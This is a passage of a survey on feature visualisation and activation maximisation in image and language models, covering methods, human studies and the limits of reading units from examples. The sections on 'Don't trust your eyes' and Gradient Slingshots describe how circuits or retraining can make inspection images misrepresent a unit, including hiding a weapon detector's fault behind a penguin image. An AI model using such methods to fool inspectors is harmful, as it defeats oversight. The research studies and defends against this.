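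Researchers now apply activation maximisation to many kinds of unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) extends it to the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers. *SALVE* (2025) uses it on SAE latents, with a total variation penalty and random shifts. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same for an SAE trained on a network that analyses images of patients' neurons, and also adds a penalty that keeps the background dark. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the neurons that contributed to a prediction, then uses MACO to visualise what activates them together.

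### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximising the activation. They noticed that pictures from earlier methods, including MACO, often repeat the same motif all over the image, such as dozens of eyes. Repetition raises the average activation of a channel, but photographs rarely look like this. Their method makes an image that affects the network in the way real images do:

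1. It collects about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the pieces of photographs that activate the unit most.
2. It runs them through the network and records how the activations of each channel are distributed over the positions in the image, for a few layers.
3. It starts from noise and changes the image until the activations in each channel have nearly the same distribution as those of the reference images.

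The method compares two distributions by sorting both sets of activations and taking the squared differences between values of the same rank. For example, a channel that detects eyes might have activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in the reference images, while a generated image full of eyes might give 0, 5, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 25, 16 and 0, and the search can reduce them only by removing eyes.

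Matching all activations would also copy things that often appear with the unit's trigger. Birds often stand on grass, so the images that activate a beak-detecting unit most would contain grass, and so would the generated picture. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore use a backward pass to estimate how much each activation contributed to the unit's activation, and multiply each activation by that estimate.

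VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified the right class for 66.6% of the VITAL images made for the network ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of the MACO images and 69.1% of real photographs. In a test on 90 hidden units, MACO's images activated the units less than the 50 photographs that activated them most, although MACO is meant to maximise activation. VITAL's images activated them slightly more than those photographs did.

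VITAL can also handle some polysemantic units by first sorting a unit's reference images into groups, then making a separate picture for each group. For example, one channel in ResNet-50 responded to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, and MACO's single picture for it was hard to interpret. VITAL's pictures for ambulances and vacuum cleaners were still confusing, and its pictures for scorpions in one vision transformer did not clearly show a scorpion.

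The reference images also limit what VITAL can reveal. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 photographs of other things into the reference set for each class, CLIP's success rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The generated picture is largely a summary of existing images, so it adds less independent evidence to the unit's top photographs than it may seem to. Generating images was originally meant to show what activates a unit without depending on a dataset, and VITAL partly gives up that advantage.

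### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

For more than ten years, researchers judged generated images mostly by how they looked. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the images help people predict a unit's activation. They used channels from many layers of Inception-V1 and images made with the 2017 method.

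In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. These reference images were generated in one condition and were photographs from ImageNet in another. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Participants picked correctly in 82% of trials with generated images and 92% with natural images. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with natural images. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Generated images therefore carry information about what activates a unit, but less than photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple comparison.

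In a second experiment with other participants, the gap was even wider, with people right 72% of the time with generated images and 91% with photographs. When people saw a single strongly activating image instead of eighteen references, the figures were 65% and 73%. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not. It also made little difference whether the channels were chosen at random or because they looked especially easy to interpret.

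The comparison may seem unfair to generated images, because participants had to judge photographs, which look more like the natural references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict activations on photographs. But a person can do well on this test without knowing which part of a photograph matters. If every reference photograph shows a dog's face, the participant will pick the photograph of a dog, whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. Generated images should have their greatest advantage when the task is to work out which of these features the unit responds to.

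### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The same group tested this a year later in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, one with a square patch where it lowered the activation most and one with the patch where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, so they needed to know what in the photograph the unit was responding to.

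Each of 250 people recruited online saw one of five kinds of reference image, with 50 people for each kind:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated | 67% |
| Natural, mixed, or natural with all but the key region blurred | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The generated images helped people no more than the other kinds of reference image did, even on a task designed around their supposed strength. Every kind helped a little, raising accuracy by six or seven percentage points over having no reference images. Simple rules came close to the accuracy people reached with the images. Always choosing the copy whose patch covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch hid the plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

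People did well on some units but were near chance on many others, and they generally did better when the two patches had very different effects. A square patch is also imprecise, since it may cover only part of what matters or cover other things as well. The experiment therefore shows that generated images gave no special insight into causes on this task, but they might on one that covered parts of the image more precisely.

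Newer methods do better on similar tasks. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a version of the patch test using output-layer units from three networks. People who saw images made with the 2017 method did not do significantly better than people who saw none, but people who saw MACO images did. In a smaller test by Görgün and colleagues, with 42 people and nine hidden units, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. These scores are much higher than those from 2021, so the questions were probably easier. Neither study included a group that saw natural photographs, which had beaten the older generated images, so we don't know whether the newer images are better than photographs.

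### Larger networks are not easier to explain

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. There was some reason to hope so, because larger networks have room to give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. More than 1,900 people took the earlier test of choosing between two photographs, this time for 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

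None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all of them. Natural images helped more than generated ones for every network, including one trained to withstand small alterations, although generated images worked better for that network than for most others. With generated images, scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks. The researchers had adjusted the image generation for each network, but the method had been developed for GoogLeNet, so part of this difference may be due to the method rather than the units.

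In the standard task, the two photographs are the ones in ImageNet that activate the unit most and least. The 2023 study also tried slightly less extreme photographs, from around the top and bottom 1% of activations, while keeping the reference images the same. For the two networks tested this way, scores fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with generated ones. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the less extreme photographs formed a separate group with a different trigger.

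This seriously limits what people can learn from such displays, because nearly all of a unit's activations fall below its top 1%, and people could barely predict those from generated images. The tests also don't measure how the unit's activation affects the output, since participants only judged what activates it.

### A circuit that changes the picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked instead, in *Don't trust your eyes*, which first appeared in 2023, whether a generated image could completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. They began by building a network in which this happens.

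Their method adds a small circuit of six units. One existing unit, F, responds to feathers, and another, D, responds to doughnuts. A new unit, E, looks at the input and outputs 1 if it is a natural image and 0 if it is an image from a feature visualisation search. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. Two further units use E as a switch, and a last one adds them up:

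B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, say 100. Suppose the input is a photograph of a feather, with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B = ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and C = ReLU(8 − 0) = 8, so A = 8, the same as the feather unit. During a search, E = 0, so B = D and C = 0. The gradient of A is then the gradient of the doughnut unit, and the search produces a picture of a doughnut. A viewer would think that A detects doughnuts, although on photographs it responds only to feathers.

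Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit behind every output unit of Inception-V1 and could make the image generated for each unit show a different class, or even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the switch was right 99.5% of the time. They also found a method that needs no switch. Generated images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so they added units that stay at zero for all photographs and become active only at these high levels. In a layer of ResNet-50, this made the generated images for all 512 units look nearly the same without changing the network's accuracy.

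Someone who inspected the structure of either network would find the extra parts, and nobody expects an ordinary network to contain a circuit like this. The demonstration proves that a unit can respond to generated images and photographs in unrelated ways, so that a generated image reveals nothing about how the unit responds to photographs. It does not establish whether this happens in ordinary networks.

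### How an ordinary network processes generated images

To find out, Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each class of an unaltered Inception-V1. If the image for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, then the image and the photographs should activate many of the same units on the way to the output. The researchers compared activations in each layer using a rank correlation, which measures whether two images activate the layer's units in a similar order of strength. They then rescaled the results so that 1 means the generated image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of a different class are.

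The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the response to the generated image of a cat was about as similar to the responses to photographs of cats as the response to a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Some difference in the early layers is expected, because they respond to colours and textures, and a generated picture has unusual colours and often lacks a normal background. But the first two thirds also include layers that researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, and those layers should respond to a good generated picture of a cat much as they do to a natural one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that generated images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

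Their evidence supports this for the route through the network. It is weaker evidence about the output unit itself, which responds strongly to both kinds of image. The experiment also covers only one network, its output units and the 2017 method. VITAL's pictures should score higher, but that would be partly because VITAL makes them by matching activations in several layers to those of real images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the check would not be enough to make a method trustworthy.

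### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The last part of the paper is a mathematical analysis of how well a person could predict a unit's activation with the best information that activation maximisation could provide. The person knows which inputs activate the unit most and least, and the activation on each, and must predict the activation on another input.

One rule is always available, which is to predict the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum. Its error can never exceed half the distance between them:

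error ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

By the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function f, there is another function with the same two extreme inputs and values for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least this much. A person who sees only the extremes cannot tell the two functions apart.

Two simple functions of a number x between 0 and 1 show the problem:

f(x) = x¹⁰

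g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both f and g increase throughout, from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell whether the value at 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and has to make the same prediction for both functions. A prediction of 0.5 is off by almost 0.5 each time, and any other prediction is further off for one of the two.

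The theorem still holds when the function is known to be a neural network, a network trained to fit data, or a function that only rises. Similar results hold for convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. A full guarantee exists only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. If a function is known to change very slowly, one can at least tell from the extremes whether another value is closer to the top or the bottom.

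The theorem shows that for every unit there could be another with the same extremes and very different behaviour, so the extremes alone cannot guarantee correct predictions. It does not show that training ever produces such a unit. It also concerns the worst input, and a prediction can fail there and still be good on most photographs. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, which used an actual trained network, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images, so the images were not useless. People bring their own assumptions to the task, for instance that photographs with similar contents activate a unit to a similar degree. These assumptions are often right for trained networks, but the pictures do not guarantee that they are.

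The same reasoning applies to photographs as well as generated images. The top and bottom examples from a dataset are also extremes, so they don't show what happens at the values in between. People's scores dropped sharply with both kinds of reference image once the photographs were slightly less extreme, which is consistent with this.

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use generated images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. A generated image of a doughnut is a good reason to test whether a unit responds to doughnuts, but it does not replace that test. They also recommend always looking at dataset examples alongside the generated images, and checking new methods by comparing activations layer by layer, as they did.

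### Changing the picture without changing the structure

The added circuits are easy to find because they change the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that retraining the existing weights can achieve much the same effect. A search starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. Their method reshapes the unit's activation on such images so that the gradient leads to a picture the attacker has chosen, while penalising any change in how the layer responds to real images.

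They applied this to the unit for wolf spiders in ResNet-50. After retraining, the image generated for the unit had the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian, but not the full composition of the target photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from everything else as well as before. Larger networks were generally easier to manipulate with little loss of accuracy. The attack also worked better when the target was a natural image, especially one that shared some features with what the unit already responded to.

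In a second example, Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector on data that labelled every assault rifle "not a weapon", so it let all of them pass. An inspector who generated an image for the direction that represents assault rifles would normally see a rifle. If the inspector also found that this direction pushes the output towards "not a weapon", the fault would be obvious. After the manipulation, the generated image showed a penguin, which could hide the fault. The direction still identified assault rifles perfectly, and the detector still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

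The proposed defence is to look at the photographs that activate the unit most. Retraining has to preserve the unit's response to real images for the network to keep working properly, so these photographs should still show what the unit detects. The results support this. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the assault rifle direction were the same before and after retraining, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 of the 100 stayed the same, and the only Dalmatian among them ranked first.

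This check fails if the inspector's photographs don't include what the direction responds to, in this case assault rifles. Other researchers have also shown that retraining can change which photographs activate a unit most. But this manipulation changes how the unit responds to real images, so testing the unit on new photographs can expose the manipulation, while generating another picture cannot.

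## Why text is harder to treat in the same way

The image searches described so far change pixels a little at a time. Text can't be changed gradually, and when researchers search among the vectors that lie between words, the result usually matches no word. Better search algorithms can get around both difficulties, but two other problems would remain even if a search always found the text that activates a unit most. The word on which a unit is active may not be the word that made it active, and a person has to work out a rule from a set of texts instead of seeing it in a picture.

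### There are no small steps between tokens

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model whose SAE latents researchers often study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token prompts. Even a search that starts from one such prompt and replaces a single token has about 2.6 million candidates to try in one round, because each of the ten positions could take any of the 256,000 tokens.

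Trying every possible input is feasible only for the shortest inputs. The web page *Language Model Features* describes running all 50,257 one-token inputs through the smallest version of GPT-2 in about two seconds. At that speed, all two-token inputs would take about 28 hours, and all three-token inputs about 160 years.

The main difficulty is that the numbering of tokens is arbitrary, so token 101 may have nothing in common with token 100. Pixel values also come in steps, but a brightness of 100 is almost the same as a brightness of 101. The gradient can therefore show which nearby images activate the unit more, and rounding the final image to whole values hardly changes it. The number of possibilities is a lesser problem, since there are far more images than prompts. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an image of 224 by 224 pixels can take 256 values, there are more than 10³⁶²'⁰⁰⁰ possible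 images.

It is still possible to compute a gradient for text. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors has one entry for every token at every position. If g_a is the entry for the current token and g_b the entry for a candidate at the same position, the estimated effect of the swap is

f(new) − f(old) ≈ g_b − g_a

But a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the gradient is accurate only for small changes. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate on 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B by trying swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. A token near the top of this ranking was hardly more likely to raise the activation than one near the bottom. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the gradient is still useful, though noisy.

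For some latents, the search can have very little to guide it. Suppose a latent responds to a single token, and the search measures its activation at the end of the prompt. Only one of the 2.6 million possible swaps puts the right token there. Cardoso and colleagues compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack. A word is either in the prompt or not, whereas even a faint trace of a pattern in an image can raise the activation a little.

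Algorithms that swap real tokens now find strongly activating prompts for many latents, but none is guaranteed to find the best of the 10⁵⁴ possible prompts.

### The best continuous input is not a word

One way to avoid swaps is to adjust embeddings smoothly by gradient ascent, then replace each one with the embedding of the nearest token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small network trained on image captions. They measured nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The optimised embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. The real words that replaced them activated the neurons less strongly than phrases taken from existing captions.

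Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, ran a much larger test on BERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions at once. They sampled 924 neurons, 77 from each of its 12 layers, and did the following for each one:

1. They gave BERT an input with room for one word, between the markers that open and close a text.
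2. In place of a one-hot vector, they put a list of 30,522 numbers there, one for each token in the vocabulary. The numbers could take any value, so the resulting embedding could be any mixture of token embeddings.
3. They changed these numbers by gradient ascent for 5,000 steps to raise the neuron's activation.
4. They went through the whole vocabulary to find the token that activated the neuron most and the token whose embedding was nearest to the optimised vector.

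The optimised vectors produced a mean activation of 42.5, about 33 times the 1.28 produced by the best real word for each neuron. The vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the embeddings of those words, so length explains little of the gap. The mean cosine similarity between a vector and its nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit". The words nearest to the vector for one first-layer neuron were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the vector was not the one that activated the neuron most.

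A similarity of 0.124 is no better than chance. If 30,522 embeddings pointed in random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, the nearest one to any given vector would have a similarity of about 0.15. Real embeddings are not random, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the nearest word is meaningful.

*Language Model Features* objects to using cosine similarity in this way, because typical values shrink as the number of dimensions grows. In Llama 7B, a larger model, one optimised embedding was much closer to "calling" than the embedding of "called" is. But the page also contains evidence that searching among embeddings finds the wrong words. For the first two neurons it examined in GPT-2, "Pwr" and "Claud" gave the highest activations when every token was tried, while gradient ascent arrived at "for" and "im". In Llama 7B, gradient ascent produced "called" repeated five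 times for the same neuron, both in the trained model and in one with random weights. Like the heatmaps that hardly changed when researchers randomised an image network, this result cannot show what the model learned in training.

The nearest words can mislead even when a vector has a clear function. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts for a version of GPT-2. A continuous prompt is a list of trained vectors placed in front of a text to make a model do a task. The researchers added a penalty that kept the vectors close to the embeddings of an unrelated text, either a random sentence or the instructions for a different task. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the words nearest to the trained prompt overlapped 98% with the unrelated text, yet accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%.

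On four of their five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy at most 2%. Such prompts were easier to find in larger models and harder to find when they were only four tokens long. The results show that a vector's nearest words put little limit on what it makes the model do. They do not show how often those words mislead by accident, because Khashabi and colleagues were looking for misleading prompts.

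### The dispute over inputs that match no word

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are poor explanations of single neurons in BERT, because even the best word produces only about 3% of the activation that a neuron can reach. They also criticise methods that force the search to end on real words, such as the Gumbel-softmax method that Poerner and colleagues used. Such methods can't find the input that activates a neuron most if it lies between words or far from all of them.

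One objection is that BERT does not receive such vectors in ordinary use, because each of its input vectors combines the embedding of a real token with information about the token's position. The neuron may never reach an activation of 42.5 on real text, and it could still have a clear role within the range it does reach. Image searches have the same problem when they produce static unlike anything the network saw in training. Baeumel and colleagues accept that their vectors may be adversarial inputs of this kind. They suggest steering the search towards real embeddings, and report that their first attempts brought the vectors closer to words.

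The 3% figure also depends on comparing the vectors with single words, each presented alone. A neuron that responds to negation or to the end of a quotation might be weakly active on every isolated word but far more active in a suitable sentence. The result is good evidence against explaining these neurons with one word each, but longer texts might still explain them.

The objection is weaker for continuous prompts, because people who use them do give a model vectors that match no word. How a unit responds to such vectors therefore matters in practice. A person would still need a way to interpret these vectors, and the nearest words do not provide one.

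Baeumel and colleagues also tested how many neurons they had to optimise together before the result resembled a word. They ran each of 100 words through BERT and selected the neurons that came closest to their own highest activation on any word. They then searched for a vector that raised the group's average activation.

| Neurons in the group | Mean similarity of the vector to the word | Cases where the word was the nearest token |
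|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.085 | 48% |
| 250 | 0.207 | 67% |
| 450 | 0.266 | 65% |

With 250 neurons selected for "hilltop", the tokens nearest the optimised vector were "hilltop", "rooftop" and "horizon". Optimised vectors activated groups of 450 neurons only 1.7 times as strongly as the words did. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

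The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that gradient ascent can arrive near a word when the target is specific enough. The researchers picked each group of neurons by its response to the word, and a vector that must activate hundreds of such neurons at once cannot differ much from that word. The search could therefore recover "hilltop" even if BERT never used those 250 neurons as a group.

Searching only among real tokens avoids vectors that match no word, because every candidate is text that the model could receive. However, such a search cannot move in small steps.

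### Where a unit is active and why it is active

When a search finds a text that strongly activates a unit, a heat map can show the token where the activation is highest. That token may not be the cause, because attention copies information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, this information can come only from earlier tokens. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses language models to write explanations of neurons, therefore instructs these models not to mention words that come after the activation. In BERT, the cause can come before or after the token.

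A short example is "John hates parties," including the comma. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in several language models whose activation is high for positive sentiment and low for negative. They also found that the models store sentiment at commas, which have none of their own. In simplified form, this works as follows:

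1. The comma starts with the same embedding as any other comma, which says nothing about John.
2. At the comma, an attention layer computes a query that matches the key at "hates", and copies information from that position.
3. The comma's list of numbers now includes negative sentiment, which lowers the activation of the sentiment direction there.

Replacing "hates" with "loves" would raise the activation on the comma, even though the comma would be the same. Someone who saw only a brightly coloured comma might conclude that the unit responds to punctuation.

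Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it stores at the comma. In their stories, one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to say whether one of the two feels excited or nervous about an invitation. When they replaced the information that attention reads at the commas with information from a story in which the feelings were reversed, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 37%. Doing the same at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%. The punctuation mattered more when there was more irrelevant text between the characters' preferences and the question, and after 22 extra tokens it had slightly more effect than the words.

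The same happened with real film reviews. On reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop nearly half as large.

Context can also reverse the sign of the activation on a word that does have a sentiment. In "Don't doubt it", the activation on "doubt" is negative in GPT-2's first layers and positive by the tenth. The word "Don't" makes it positive, but a heat map of the later layer would colour "doubt".

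A neuron's activation sometimes depends on many surrounding words, with no single word as the cause. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses GPT-2's weights to calculate how the surrounding words affect first-layer neurons when the current token is "the". One neuron becomes more active after words such as "colour", "Labour" and "BBC", and less active after "color", "Texas" and "baseball". It distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English, and can be active on "the" even though the word is the same in both. For the neurons Gibson identified this way, the calculated and actual effects of context had a median correlation of 0.95.

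To look for the tokens that activate a neuron, a researcher can replace tokens and measure how the activation changes, much as others cover parts of a photograph. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, tried 32 replacements at each position of a prompt. In their three examples from the language model Pythia-12B, a neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended on earlier ones. Replacing single tokens works well when one word matters a great deal. But if a neuron responds to British spelling and a passage contains thirty instances of it, replacing any one would probably change the activation little. The researcher would have to guess the pattern first and then replace them all.

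Information can also be present at a position where the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright". In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break after that word. They then replaced those activations with ones from a line that ended in a different sound. In Gemma-3-27B, the model switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In all the other models, the replacement had almost no effect, because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the line. In most of these models, a unit that tracks rhyme could therefore be active at the line break without its activity there affecting the poem.

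Better methods for finding text that activates a unit do not solve this problem, because they do not identify which part of the text matters. Finding that out requires further experiments on the text. The same is true of images, especially in vision transformers, where a unit can also be active on one patch because of another.

### Working out a rule from a set of texts

A person can quickly form an idea of what nine pictures of dogs' faces have in common, often within seconds. Nine passages of text take longer to read, and they may share a topic, a grammatical construction, a few letters or a likely next word. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) treats a good label as one that lets a person predict where a feature activates. Many rules can fit the same passages but lead to different predictions about new ones.

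*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method for labelling SAE latents from their directions instead of from example texts. It discusses a latent that Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, describes as responding to "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The token with the highest activation in all the top examples is "forever", and the new method labels the latent "forever". Both labels fit the examples, but only the broader one predicts that the latent will respond to "an eternal flame". More passages containing "forever" would not settle which label is right, but running that phrase through the model would help. Another latent activates on words that begin with "gu", such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", which have no shared meaning.

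Cardoso and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they asked three people to rate how clearly a generated prompt showed what a latent responds to. Some latents were so hard to work out from their top examples that the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and showed them to the raters. Some of these raised the scores of certain next tokens, which did not always appear in the text, and others responded to the text's structure. Even with explanations and examples, the raters agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

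A language model can read far more examples than a person and propose a rule for what a part of the network responds to, but the rule still needs testing on texts that could prove it wrong. Search algorithms can supply such texts, but a person needs longer to read a set of passages than to take in a picture.

A quick impression of an image can be wrong, as the tests with partly covered photographs showed, so the advantage of images over text is smaller than it seems. We can't tell from a picture of a dog's face which part of it a unit responds to, or from a passage about eternity whether the unit responds to one word or to the idea.

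Polysemantic units, such as the image neuron that responds to cats and cars, make both kinds of display hard to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues also show why training can favour such neurons even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one of them is present at a time, and each requires a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is certain when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average cross-entropy is

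¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the average is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

A lower loss is better, so training favours the neuron with two unrelated triggers. The same calculation applies to an image network that learns to choose among four classes by minimising cross-entropy. A better search could find both triggers of such a neuron, but no single rule would describe them.

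## Finding existing text that activates a unit

Most studies of language models do not generate text for a unit. They look for it in a large collection of existing text, or corpus, in four steps:

1. They run the corpus through the model and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. They keep the passages with the highest activations.
3. They colour each token in these passages by the unit's activation, with stronger colours for higher values.
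4. A person or another language model reads the passages and writes a short label, such as "days of the week".

One run through the corpus can find passages for thousands of units, whereas a search for new text has to be repeated for each one. Thompson and colleagues, for example, scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the 64 passages that activated a neuron most.

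### The public page for a latent

Researchers call the resulting display a feature dashboard. Neuronpedia publishes one for each SAE latent in its database. A typical page has a label, usually written by a language model, above a list of top passages with coloured tokens. It also has a histogram of the latent's activations and a list of the output tokens whose scores the latent raises or lowers most. Visitors can test the label by typing in their own text and seeing where the latent activates.

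Some latents are easy to interpret from such a page. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes "token-aligned" latents, which activate on variants of one token, such as "Snake", "SNAKE" and "snakes". Other latents activate on passages that share a theme but have no word in common. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* discusses a latent in the language model Gemma-2B whose top passages on Neuronpedia all concern mental images and insights.

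A list of top passages cannot show where a latent unexpectedly fails to activate. *A is for Absorption* is named after this kind of failure. For example, a latent may seem to activate on all words beginning with S but stay at zero on "snake" because a more specific snake latent activates there instead. The top passages would all fit the label "words beginning with S", so someone would have to type in other words that fit the label to find the exception.

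Researchers can also list a latent's likely triggers without running any text through the model. Liu and Deng compare the latent's direction in the SAE's encoder with the embedding of every token and list the closest matches. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* tried something similar and found that about 100 tokens came up for almost every latent, because their embeddings lie near the average of all embeddings. Correcting for this produced sensible lists for latents that respond to a particular word. The method ignores context, though, so it is little help in explaining a latent that activates on a word only in certain sentences.

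### Which words the activation depends on

Colouring text by activation shows where a unit is active, but not which words caused the activation. Replacing tokens can show this, just as covering parts of a photograph can show which parts activate a unit in an image model.

Thompson and colleagues replaced each token with 32 alternatives, one at a time, and recorded how far the activation fell each time. In their display, each token's colour shows the largest fall and the height of its bar shows the smallest.

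Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on the comma in "John loves parties," and only two alternatives are tried for each token. Replacing "loves" with "adores" leaves the activation at 4.8, while replacing it with "hates" cuts it to 0.3. The largest fall, 4.7, gives "loves" a dark colour, and the smallest, 0.2, gives it a short bar. The unit therefore depends on the word's meaning but not on that exact word. If replacing the comma with a dash or a semicolon hardly changes the activation, the comma stays pale. Colouring by activation would instead make the comma dark and "loves" pale.

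How important a token looks depends on which alternatives are substituted for it. Thompson and colleagues pick the alternatives with the same gradient step they use to search for prompts that activate a neuron, so the alternatives probably tend to keep the activation high. A tall bar is therefore good evidence that a token matters, since even these alternatives failed to keep the activation high. But a token that looks unimportant might look more important if the alternatives were chosen at random.

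*N2G* (2023) uses this kind of test to describe a neuron. It cuts each passage that activates the neuron down to the part needed to activate it, then measures how much each remaining token matters to the activation. A later version, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), then replaces the important tokens with likely substitutes from DistilBERT, a small language model, to find other texts that activate the neuron. The result is a graph with activating tokens in red and the required context in blue. One graph shows a neuron that activates on "except" when any of several other tokens comes before it. The graphs make definite predictions, which the researchers tested on new text for 50 random neurons in each layer.

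### How deleting words can mislead

An older way to measure a word's importance is to delete it. If f(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to its answer y for the text x, and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, the importance of the word is

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this measure in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by repeatedly deleting the least important word for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The words that remained should have been the ones that mattered to the answer.

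The remaining words were mostly nonsense. One model read a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Reducing the question to "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions for this task averaged 2.3 words. People given the reduced questions scored 32, while people given the full questions scored 81. When other people compared a reduced question with one that had lost the same number of words at random, they preferred each about half the time.

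The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one supposedly unimportant word was removed.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the models' overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data. After they trained the reading model to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average length of a reduced question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The models date from before 2018, and the experiment concerned their answers, not single units. But the same problem can affect a unit, because deleting a word may change the unit's activation simply by making the text strange.

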